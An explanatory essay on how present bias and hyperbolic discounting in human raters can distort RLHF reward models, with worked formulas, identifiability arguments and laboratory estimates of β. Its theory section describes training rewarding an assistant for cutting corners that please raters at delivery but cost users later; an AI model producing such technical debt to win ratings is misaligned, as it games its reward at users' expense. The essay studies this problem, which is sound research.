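# Present bias and hyperbolic discounting in human raters of AI outputs

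## What raters judge, when they judge it, and how discounting is described

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on the judgements of raters, who may be hired annotators or users clicking a button. A rater reads an answer or runs a piece of code, then says whether it is good or which of two is better. Most raters judge the output when it is delivered, before it has had any later consequences. Economists and psychologists use the term present bias for the extra weight people give to what happens now over everything that happens later. Hyperbolic discounting is a related pattern in which people discount future outcomes steeply over short delays and less steeply as the delay grows. If raters have these habits, they will favour work that pleases at once but causes problems later, and an assistant trained on their ratings may produce more of it.

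Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a module that imports customer records. The code arrives within a minute and passes its tests, and she clicks the thumbs-up. Eight weeks later, her team has to support a second file format, and a colleague finds four slightly different copies of the parsing rules in the code. The repair takes three days. Software engineers call code like this technical debt because it saves effort now but makes later changes take more work. The repair is a delayed consequence of the output, but nobody goes back to change the thumbs-up.

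### From a rating to a trained assistant

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: developers collect feedback from people, fit a reward model to it, and then optimise the assistant against that model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and well-documented example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors read prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, and ranked between four and nine responses to each. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The preference data are the records of which response in each pair a person preferred. The researchers then trained the reward model, a language model modified to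 give a single number, r, for any prompt and response, so that the preferred response in each pair tended to get the higher number. In the formula they used, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a one-point lead means odds of about 73 to 27. Finally, a learning algorithm changed the assistant so that its responses scored higher.

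The rater takes part only in the first of these steps. In the last, the reward model scores each finished response, and the training episode ends there. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that RLHF sets the algorithm's discount factor to 1 and allows no further action after the response. A factor of 1 means the algorithm adds no discounting of its own, but the episode also contains no later rewards to discount. The eight-week repair can therefore affect training only if a rater thought of it and marked the code down.

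In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response. If a rater marks a response down slightly because it will need fixing later, the pair reflects this only if it changes which response is chosen.

The lecture also shows where ratings now come from. Annotators compare answers in research tools, ChatGPT users sometimes see two answers side by side, and many products offer only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In each case, people rate the answer while it is on the screen. Lambert worries that preferences drift during and after labelling while developers keep training on the old labels. Practitioners mostly assume that this drift does no harm, and Lambert and colleagues list that among the field's untested assumptions.

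### What the forms ask

A rater who did think of the repair could still lower the score, so the wording of the question matters. InstructGPT's labelers gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction, contained a hallucination or gave harmful advice. The instructions for the final evaluations came closest to covering later consequences. When outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers had to consider which was more likely to harm an end user, including by damaging equipment or property. In borderline cases, they had to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a question about the moment of receipt. Earlier, while collecting the training data, the researchers had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first.

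*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent guidelines, published with NVIDIA's open set of over 40,000 comparisons. Annotators scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then indicated which of the two they preferred and how strongly. Annotators of the 8,857 coding samples needed work experience in software engineering, and they also had to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable and followed an established style. Comments and style affect how easily the code can be maintained, so these raters catch some of the problems that would appear later. They might still miss the duplicated parsing rules, which can be well commented in all four places.

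Neither InstructGPT's form nor the five HelpSteer3 scales include a question about an output's negative effects weeks or months later. Both include a score for overall quality, in which a thoughtful rater could take such effects into account. Lambert notes that people outside the labs rarely see the instructions, so it is hard to know how much other companies' forms differ.

### Three formulas for a discount

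Suppose the repair will cost $1,000. A discount formula gives the weight of that future sum in a decision today. The oldest in common use is exponential:

V = A × e^(−rt)

Here A is the amount, r the annual rate and t the delay in years. Each additional week of delay reduces the present value by the same percentage. At an ordinary interest rate of 5% a year, a $1,000 repair eight weeks away counts as $992 today. This reduction of less than 1% is too small to explain why anyone would neglect the repair.

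Paul Samuelson introduced a version of this model in 1937 but doubted that it described real people, according to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002). Richard Thaler's 1981 experiment supported his doubt. Thaler asked people how large a prize would have to be for them to wait for it instead of taking $15 now. *Exponential discounting anomalies* (Collins) gives the median answers as $30 for three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. Solving 15 = 60 × e^(−r) gives an annual discount rate of 139% for the one-year wait. The same calculation gives annual rates of 277% for three months and 63% for three years. Someone with a constant rate of 139% would have asked for about $21 after three months and $960 after three years.

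The hyperbolic formula allows the rate to fall:

V = A / (1 + kD)

D is the delay and k sets the steepness of the discounting. With k at 3 per year, the formula gives $60 for one year, as in the experiment, and predicts $26 for three months and $150 for three years. Neither prediction matches Thaler's medians exactly, but both are closer than the exponential predictions, and the three-year one is much closer. The implied discount rate is k/(1 + kD), which falls from 300% a year at the start to 75% after twelve months.

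A falling discount rate, unlike a constant one, leads people to change their minds as the date approaches. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The psychiatrist George Ainslie reports that people regularly reverse their preferences this way when the money is weeks, months or years off, but not when experimenters pay out small sums within a single session. People also do this with goods. In an experiment that Collins describes, Read and van Leeuwen had 200 people choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose a healthy one. When they could choose again a week later, only 25% of the men and 11% of the women did. A developer with this habit might favour tidy, slower code when delivery is a month away, but the quick version once it is in front of her.

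The third formula, the β–δ model, puts all of this extra impatience at the boundary between now and later:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The u terms are the benefits or costs in each period. Collins explains in *Present bias* that δ takes off a constant proportion per period, while β, a number between 0 and 1, applies once to everything that is not immediate. With β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, an outcome one period away counts at 0.675 of its value, and one eight periods away at 0.32. Without β the figures would be 0.9 and 0.43. Over a delay of weeks δ hardly matters, so nearly everything depends on β. Experimenters have to estimate β, and 0.75 is only Collins's illustration. The effect of β also depends on which outcomes count as immediate. The developer enjoys working code today, so β shrinks the later repair but not the benefit. If both lay in the future, β would shrink them equally and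 her ranking would not change.

Applied to the $1,000 repair, the formulas give these weights at the moment of rating:

| Formula | Repair in eight weeks | Repair in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 5% a year | $992 | $951 |
| Exponential, 139% a year | $808 | $250 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 3 per year | $684 | $250 |
| β–δ, with β = 0.75 and 5% a year | $744 | $713 |

The second and third rows match at one year because both reproduce Thaler's one-year answer. At eight weeks, the hyperbolic discounter neglects far more of the cost than the other does.

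Still, none of these rates reduces the cost of the repair to nothing. Frederick and colleagues report that, for a wait of only one month, Thaler's subjects gave answers that imply a rate of 345% a year, and even at that rate about $590 of the cost would still count. That rate also comes from questions about small gains, whereas a repair is a loss and often a large one, and people tend to discount losses less than gains. When Thaler had people imagine a traffic fine that they could pay later, their answers implied much lower rates, and in many studies a substantial proportion preferred to take a loss at once. Rates are also lower for larger sums. People considered $4,000 in a year equal to $3,000 now, which implies a rate of 29%, and at that rate an eight-week delay removes only about 4% of a cost. On these figures, a rating that ignores the repair altogether probably has some cause besides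 discounting.

Whether discounting is hyperbolic is open to dispute. In 2001 Daniel Read measured discounting over a two-year period and over each of the three eight-month periods within it. People discounted more in total over the three shorter periods than over the two years as a whole. Their rate was about the same in each shorter period, which would not happen if the rate declined with time. In the studies that Frederick and colleagues compared, the decline in the discount rate also disappears when they exclude horizons of a year or less. Neither finding rules out the steep discounting of the first weeks and months, when a repair like the developer's falls due, but both are a reason not to read much into the exact shape of the curve.

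### Discounted, not foreseen, or borne by someone else

Thaler's subjects may have disliked waiting, or they may have doubted that the money would come. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" only for preferring a benefit now over later merely because it is now. A developer who thinks there is an even chance that her company will drop the product within eight weeks has good reason to halve the weight she gives the repair, even if she is not impatient. Researchers could not distinguish her from an impatient person by offering choices between money now and money later. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review in the Journal of Economic Literature, likewise attributes such choices partly to factors other than time preference.

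Both terms assume that the person knows the cost and will have to pay it. Suppose the developer's rating reflects only $250 of the $1,000. She may be discounting, knowing the full figure but giving it a quarter of its weight because it comes later. But she would give the same rating without discounting if she expected a $250 repair and counted all of it, or if she expected a $1,000 repair and knew that colleagues would do three quarters of the work.

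People may neglect a future cost because they fail to foresee it. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, writing in 1889, thought that people picture their future wants incompletely, and added "all those wants that never come to mind at all." There is more direct evidence for AI outputs. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which people missed security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants, and another in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. Those people could hardly discount a cost they had not noticed. A rater may also foresee having to repair an output but misjudge how unpleasant that will be, which psychologists call an affective forecasting error.

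Hired raters are the clearest case of people judging outputs whose consequences fall on someone else. InstructGPT's labelers were not the people who wrote the prompts, and an annotator who compares two pieces of code will normally maintain neither. She doesn't benefit if the code works today or lose time if it causes problems in two months. Her own time preference therefore has little effect on her judgment, except through her guess at what a user would want. Her pay can matter more. Casper and colleagues observe that evaluators often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners.

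Changing what the developer knows or is responsible for can help tell the three causes apart. Telling her about the duplicated rules before she rates the code should lower her rating if she had not foreseen the repair, but not if she had foreseen and discounted it. Making her responsible for the whole repair should lower her rating if she had been counting on her colleagues. A hindsight rating, given after the repair, is less helpful. By then she knows how much work the repair took, and that work is no longer in the future, so her rating would fall whether she had failed to foresee it or had discounted it.

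## Theory: what a reward model learns from raters who discount

AI researchers have suggested that assistants could learn their raters' impatience. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists myopia among the biases that could influence raters' judgments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) mentions hyperbolic discounting in its account of how RLHF can inherit human irrationality. Simple algebra shows how large the effect would be for a given β, and why the ratings alone would not reveal its cause.

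### What a present-biased rater gets wrong

InstructGPT's developers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn scores into probabilities. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also gives a form of the model in which each output has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the output's score, produces the logistic formula, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

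Suppose output A gives a benefit g at delivery and causes a harm c some weeks later, while output B does neither. Ordinary interest is negligible over a few weeks, so A's total value is g − c. A rater who counts the harm in full prefers A only if g > c.

A present-biased rater values A at g − βc. If c is smaller than g, she correctly prefers A. If c is larger than g/β, the discounted harm βc still outweighs the benefit g, and she correctly prefers B. If c is between g and g/β, she prefers A even though it does more harm than good.

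With mild present bias this range is narrow. At β = 0.9 she misjudges costs of up to 1.11 times the benefit, and at β = 0.7 costs of up to 1.43 times. But she may also doubt that the cost will come. If it is in fact certain and she gives it only a 30% chance, the range becomes much wider:

| β | Largest cost she accepts if she expects it for certain | Largest cost she accepts if she gives it a 30% chance |
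|---|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 1.00g | 3.33g |
| 0.9 | 1.11g | 3.70g |
| 0.7 | 1.43g | 4.76g |

With β = 0.9, the developer with the duplicated parsing rules approves of the code if having it today is worth more than $900 to her, even though the repair would cost $1,000. If she also thinks there is only a 30% chance of needing the repair, that threshold falls to $270. Most of the drop from $1,000 comes from the low probability, which alone would lower the threshold to $300.

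Raters do not always choose the output they value more, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the choice as partly random. It divides the difference in value by a noise scale, which sets how random the choice is, and then applies the logistic formula. With g = 1, c = 1.3, β = 0.7 and a noise scale of 0.2, the rater values A at 1 − 0.91 = 0.09 and chooses it in about 61% of comparisons. A rater who counted the whole cost would value A at −0.3 and choose it about 18% of the time.

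### Why more ratings do not remove the error

The standard error of that 61% is about five percentage points with 100 independent ratings and about half a point with 10,000. The extra ratings make the estimate more precise but don't correct the raters' bias. Majority voting amplifies the bias. If 101 such raters vote on the pair, A wins about 99% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that independent errors centred on the right answer tend to average out as the data grow, but a persistent shift in one direction can survive the averaging. The paper is about raters who work under stress and presents no data for its hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias. Some raters will be more present-biased than others, but as long as β is below 1 for all of them, they all err in A's favour.

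Pooling raters with different values of β creates a further problem, because their combined preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, when this happens, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs people compared. Suppose half the raters count the later cost in full and half have β = 0.7, and add a third output, A2, with twice A's benefit and twice its cost. On the numbers above, A beats B in 40% of comparisons and A2 beats A in 40%. Scores that fit those two results predict that A2 beats B in 30% of comparisons, but the pooled raters would choose it in 38%. A2's score therefore depends on whether developers mostly showed raters A2 against A or A2 against B.

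Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only preserve the ranking of outputs under the true reward, not their exact scores. Present-biased ratings fail even this weaker requirement, because they rank A above B when the true reward ranks B higher.

### What training then rewards

Once the reward model has learned g − βc, training changes the assistant to raise that score. At β = 0.7, a change that adds one unit of benefit at delivery raises the score if it adds less than 1.43 units of later cost.

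The damage this does depends on which shortcuts are available. Suppose the assistant can cut corners to any degree h, which gives a benefit of h at delivery and later harm of h²/2, so each further shortcut does more harm than the last. The user would be best off with h = 1, which is worth a net 0.5 to her. If raters have β = 0.9, the score is highest at h = 1.11, where the work is worth 0.49 to her, and if they have β = 0.7, it is highest at h = 1.43, where the work is worth 0.41. But if raters have β = 0.9 and also think the harm has only a 30% chance of happening, the score is highest at h = 3.7, where the user is 3.2 worse off than with no work at all.

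This curve for the later downside is invented, and a different one would give different losses. On this curve, the outcome changes from a small loss to outright harm once raters give the later downside less than half its weight. If present bias were the only cause, β would have to be below 0.5 for that to happen.

Real training usually stops well short of the highest score, because developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Gao and colleagues in which optimising hard against an imperfect reward model made true performance worse. Developers can reduce that problem with a reward model that predicts ratings more accurately, but if the ratings were present-biased, the predictions would be too.

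### What ratings at delivery cannot reveal

β and c appear only as a product in the rater's valuation, g − βc. A rater with β = 0.7 and c = 1.3 therefore behaves exactly like a rater with no present bias (β = 1) and c = 0.91. Both choose A 61% of the time, so developers can't tell them apart by repeating the question.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general result that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. It adds that this does no harm when all the candidates lead to the same decision. Here they lead to different decisions, because A is worth 0.09 if the cost is 0.91, and the assistant should produce it, but A is worth −0.3 if the cost is 1.3, and the assistant should not.

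Maintenance records could supply the missing figure. Suppose a team logs the repair, finds that it cost 1.3, and also knows the benefit and the noise scale. It can then work out that the raters gave the cost 70% of its full weight. But that 70% is itself a product:

weight = β × proportion of the cost the rater foresees × proportion she expects to bear

Any one of the three could explain the whole reduction, as with the developer whose rating reflected only $250 of her $1,000 repair. To tell which of them applies, a team has to vary something other than the number of ratings.

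### The same comparison at two dates

It can vary the delivery date, for example, by asking some raters to choose between A and B for delivery today and others to choose between the same two outputs for delivery in four weeks. In both cases, A's drawback appears eight weeks after delivery.

When delivery is four weeks away, β reduces the benefit as well as the cost, so the rater values A at β(g − c). Here that is 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21, and A's share falls from 61% to 26%. The share stays above 18% because β shrinks the difference between A and B, which makes the choice noisier.

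The next table shows what other kinds of rater would do. When delivery is today, they all give the cost 70% of the benefit's weight, so they all choose A 61% of the time.

| Why the rater gives the cost 70% weight | A's share, delivery today | Delivery in four weeks | Delivery in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.7 | 61% | 26% | 26% |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 2.79 per year | 61% | 54% | 45% |
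| Exponential discounting, 232% a year | 61% | 59% | 54% |
| She foresees 70% of the cost | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Colleagues bear 30% of the cost | 61% | 61% | 61% |

A four-week gap would detect the β–δ rater but miss the smoothly hyperbolic one, whose preference does not reverse until delivery is more than eight weeks away. An experimenter would need several dates to detect both.

If most raters chose A for today and B for later, a constant discount rate could not explain the reversal, however high the rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates Robert Strotz's 1955 result that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. A fixed failure to foresee the work could not explain the reversal either, and neither could a fixed share of the work falling on colleagues,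 because neither depends on the delivery date.

Raters could show hyperbolic discounting without being impatient. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) describe a person who has no time preference but thinks there is a constant risk that a future reward will disappear. She does not know how large the risk is, and the longer the reward survives, the lower her estimate should be. If her uncertainty follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that cannot be negative, averaging over the possible risks gives a hyperbolic discount curve.

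The developer could be in this position. Suppose she thinks her product is equally likely to be safe or in trouble, and that if it is in trouble, there is a 50% chance every four weeks that the company drops it. The product then has a 62.5% chance of lasting eight weeks. With g = 1 and c = 1.4, she compares a benefit of 1 today with an expected cost of 0.875, and chooses A. For delivery in four weeks, she compares an expected benefit of 0.75 with an expected cost of 0.79, and chooses B, reversing her preference without being impatient. An experimenter could check for this by asking her how likely the code is to still be in use at each date, or by choosing a product that the company has committed to keep.

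The benefit must also be the same at both dates. A developer with a release due on Friday has good reason to want working code more today than in four weeks, and she might reverse her choice for that reason alone.

The opposite result is also ambiguous. If a rater has β = 0.7 but sees only a 30% chance of repair work later, she chooses A 97% of the time for delivery today and 89% for delivery in four weeks. She is present-biased, but she expects so little repair work that she still usually chooses A on both dates. The test works best if the experimenter first tells raters how much repair work to expect and makes them responsible for doing it. This removes the two other causes, leaving only the effect of the date.

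### Raters who receive neither the benefit nor the cost

All of this assumes that the rater will use the output. A hired annotator will not, so β, which is extra weight on one's own present, does not apply to anything in either output.

Her choice then depends on how she understands the task. If she tries to predict which output the user would click on, and predicts well, she reproduces the user's g − βc, and the reward model learns the user's present bias from someone who may have none herself. If she asks which output would serve the user better overall, both the benefit and the cost belong to someone else, and she has no obvious reason to discount only one of them. The two-date comparison could distinguish these cases. Moving the user's delivery date from today to next month should reverse her choice if she is predicting clicks, but not if she is judging the user's overall interest.

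Her own present bias could still affect how carefully she checks the code. Reading code closely takes effort now, while any reward for careful work, such as keeping the contract, comes later. A present-biased annotator would therefore check less and notice fewer future problems, which in the data would look like a failure to foresee them. The two-date comparison would not detect this bias either, because she has to check the code today whichever date the user's delivery falls on.

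### Inferring preferences from people who discount hyperbolically

Developers could try to correct for a bias if they had a good model of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests "inverting" a model of human behaviour, which means starting from what people chose, accounting for the mistakes they are known to make, and working back to what they wanted. It cites *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which did this for simulated people who discount hyperbolically.

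Evans and colleagues simulate people walking through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store. When she nears the store, she could have donuts almost immediately, while the cafe is still some way off, so she stops and eats donuts. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she plans as if her priorities won't change. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her change of mind, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

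Alice and Beth both discount hyperbolically and differ only in how they predict their later decisions. Alice assumes she will still measure delays from today, while Beth knows she will measure them from the time of each decision.

The researchers then used an algorithm to calculate, from a sequence of walks, how probable each combination of tastes, beliefs, discount rate and planning style was. In one test, the simulated person ate at the donut store on two walks and took a detour to the cafe on a third. An algorithm that ignored time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts, and had to treat the detour as random error. The algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 0.59. It could explain the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation and the donut store visits as giving in to it.

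The researchers also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them, plus or minus seven points, thought she preferred the cafe. That is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The survey also tests against other people's intuitions, because a simulated person has no preferences beyond those the researchers gave her.

Another of their experiments bears on the difference between discounting a cost and not foreseeing it. The researchers showed people a single walk without telling them whether the walker, Alice, knew which places were open. Both the people and the algorithm favoured ordinary tastes or false beliefs over time inconsistency as explanations. For example, Alice might not have known about a nearer donut store. Temptation became the leading explanation in a different experiment, where people knew that she had accurate information and had already seen her choose the cafe twice.

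A thumbs-up contains much less information than a walk. The algorithm could pick up signs of time inconsistency when people set out for one place and ended up at another, or went out of their way to avoid a shop. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to set up an automatic check that rejects duplicated code. If the same developer later gives duplicated code a thumbs-up, the two actions together are evidence of a conflict that neither shows by itself.

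### How much remains hidden even when the discounting is known

Skalse and Abate asked how much anyone could learn from such behaviour given unlimited data. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and having exercised 30. Each comes one step after the last, and the person weights an outcome t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before buying, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worth doing. Once she has bought the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and does not buy it. A third type, whom they call resolute, keeps to her original plan and exercises.

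Their main results are negative. Even with perfect data on a person's behaviour and an exact model of how she discounts, an algorithm cannot distinguish between some sets of preferences, because they produce the same behaviour. Yet the best actions for an assistant that discounts differently can depend on which set she has. This holds in nearly every environment where decisions end after a limited number of steps, provided the person and the assistant discount the first step differently.

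In the import module example, suppose developers know that β is 0.7 and that the rater values A at 0.09. A could have a benefit of 1 and a later cost of 1.3, which would make it worth −0.3 overall. It could also have a benefit of 0.16 and a later cost of 0.1, which would make it worth 0.06. Even knowing β, the developers cannot tell which is true, because the rating combines the benefit and the cost into one number.

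These theorems concern sequences of actions, not ratings. They show that an alternative set of preferences exists, but not that it is plausible. A developer who knows roughly what a repair costs can rule out many of the alternatives.

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, reach a more hopeful result for financial advice. They give conditions under which an automated adviser could recover both what a client values and how she discounts, even if her discount rate changes over time. But the adviser must know her optimal plan for spending and investing and assume that she follows it. A company that collects thumbs-up ratings has far less information about its users. The learning algorithm that Cao, Wu and Xu tested also covers only exponential discounting.

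### Whether developers can do without assumptions

All of these methods begin with an assumption about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such an assumption is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can be defined to produce that behaviour whatever the person wants.

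"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour does not help identify what they want, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The developer's thumbs-up is consistent with her caring about the repair and discounting it, not caring about repairs at all, or hating working code and reliably choosing what she likes least. Reversing both what she wants and how she chooses gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. To exclude such explanations, an observer needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour that observation alone cannot supply.

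The example of A and B already contains a value judgement. It treats g − c as what the rater really wants and β as a mistake, which makes her choice on delivery day wrong. She could reply that enjoying working code today matters to her and that nobody has shown her other view to be correct. Skalse and Abate make the similar point that "better" no longer has a single meaning once preferences change with time. The best argument for g − c is that a β–δ rater would choose B for delivery on any later date, and that she will regret choosing A if the repair falls to her. Most people would probably accept that argument, but it still involves judging which of her preferences should count.

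In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short planning horizons and hyperbolic discounting, and measured how well an algorithm could infer what they wanted. When the algorithm had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

One of their simulations shows why. A driver merging into traffic could have any of four sets of preferences, which differ in how much speed matters to her. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same in all four cases, so an observer learns almost nothing from watching her. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake when she cares a lot about speed. Watching her gave the algorithm about half the information it would need to identify her preferences with certainty.

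When the algorithm instead treated biased people as rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A standard reward model makes a similar assumption about ratings. It treats A's 61% as a sign that A is better and the other 39% as noise. Chan and colleagues also found that the algorithm did not need an exact model of the bias. Even when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, it did better than when it assumed rationality.

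That result is encouraging for applying values of β from laboratory experiments to ratings, although the people were simulated and the researchers knew what kind of bias each one had. Suppose developers know that β is exactly 0.9 and that A's benefit is 1, and correct the ratings for β. If the rater also gave the cost of 1.3 only a 30% chance, the correction raises her estimate of the cost from 0.35 to 0.39. The corrected value of A is then 0.61, but its true value is −0.3.

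## Laboratory measurements of present bias

Present bias distorts ratings by an amount that depends on β, which economists have estimated in dozens of experiments. In most, people chose between sums of money at different dates. In some more recent experiments, they divided up food or unpleasant work, which has more in common with repairing code.

### Choice lists and divided budgets

Experimenters often use a choice list, which Cheung describes in *Time Preference* (2024) as a series of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, with one sum changing slightly from row to row. The row where a person switches shows which two sums she considers equally good.

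An experimenter needs two lists to separate β from ordinary discounting. Suppose that on the first list, a person considers $40 today as good as $50 in a month, and on the second, $45 in a month as good as $50 in two months. Both lists compare payments a month apart, so ordinary discounting affects them equally, but only the first offers money today. The β–δ formula therefore gives β = 40/45, or about 0.89.

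This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. Cheung gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. She may dislike waiting, or she may not care much about a second apple. Andreoni and Sprenger's *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* introduced the convex time budget, a method that measures both at once. People divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one option, and the interest rate changes from question to question. How they respond to the interest rate shows how quickly extra units lose value, and how their choices change when the earlier date is today gives β.

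Both methods have two problems when the rewards are money. First, people may doubt that a later payment will arrive. In another experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger, people preferred a certain early payment to a later one that had an 80% chance of arriving. When the early payment had a 50% chance and the later one a 40% chance, which is the same ratio, they became more patient. Apparent present bias may therefore be a preference for certainty. Second, people can borrow and save outside the laboratory. Someone who can borrow at 10% should take any later payment that earns more than 10% and spend borrowed cash today, so her choices would depend on her borrowing rate and not on β.

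### Dividing up unpleasant work

People can't borrow or save rows of copied text as they can money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of dull tasks. Participants copied rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking an on-screen keyboard, and played Tetris until they had completed four lines. Each task took a little under a minute.

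In week 1, participants used sliders to divide the tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2 they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers, but now the first batch was due that day. Each task done in week 2 reduced the work in week 3 by between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks, depending on the exchange rate. A random draw then picked one of the answers, and participants had to do the work it specified to receive $100 in week 7. The payment was the same however they divided the tasks, so their answers reflected only their preferences about when to work.

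The design also rules out two of the three explanations for a rating that neglects a later downside. Participants did ten tasks of each job at every session before making any decisions, so they knew what the work was like, and they had to do all of it themselves.

The researchers analysed the choices of 80 people. In week 1 they assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2, but when week 2 came they assigned it only 24.12, about 9% fewer, a difference of roughly two minutes' work. This implies a β of 0.888, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.82 to 0.95. Most of them also divided sums of $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and received any immediate share in cash. For money, β was 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only those with a three-week delay, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

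An estimated 56% of participants were present-biased about work, but 29% had the opposite bias and took on more work on the day than they had planned, perhaps to get it over with. Collecting more ratings cannot remove an error that all raters share, but these figures suggest that raters might not all share this bias, and a minority could partly offset the rest. However, each person's β is estimated from few choices, so some of the variation is probably noise. A quick test with money would not identify the present-biased workers, because a person's β for work had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their β for money.

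Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, point out a weakness in measuring β through work. Someone who copies fewer Greek letters today might use the time for housework or study instead of leisure, in which case her choice is weaker evidence of how she values free time now against later.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a slightly stronger bias with a different design. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. The β–δ formula also predicts a drop between today and every later date.

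### What people know about their own bias

Augenblick and Rabin also asked participants to predict how much work they would later choose to do. The predictions were too optimistic, and the estimates imply that participants understood at most 24% of their present bias. Their true β was 0.83, but they expected to behave as if it were at least 0.96. A developer who underestimated her present bias in the same way would be sincere but mistaken if she said she would judge next month's code on its long-term merits.

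*Working Over Time* contains some evidence of greater self-knowledge. In week 4, before a second round of work, participants could choose whether the random draw would favour the plan they made in advance or the choice they made on the day. When neither option cost anything, 59% chose to commit to the plan. In the first round, these participants had cut their work on the day by 3.58 tasks, compared with 0.89 for the others. The link suggests that some of them were aware of this tendency. It also counts against explanations such as a busy week, which would not make anyone want to commit. But demand for commitment was weak, as only about 9% would give up even 25 cents for it.

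The participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment made another error, unrelated to discounting. They wanted 4–12% less work when they decided just after finishing a batch of tasks than when they decided just before it. They seem to have acted as if their tiredness would last until the work was due, which economists call projection bias. An annotator who decides at the end of a shift how thoroughly to check tomorrow's samples might make the same mistake.

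### Why the estimates differ

People at Berkeley showed almost no present bias for money, but Cheung and colleagues found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 high-school students from relatively poor backgrounds in Guiyang, China. The students divided amounts of money, healthy food and unhealthy food between two dates three weeks apart. They made these choices twice, first a week before the earlier date and then on that date. The estimates of β were 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food.

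Behaviour changed less than those figures suggest. The median student took 4% more money and 2% more food on the early date than she had chosen a week before. The researchers estimated β by fitting a model to all the choices, so its size depends on the model as well as on how much people changed their minds.

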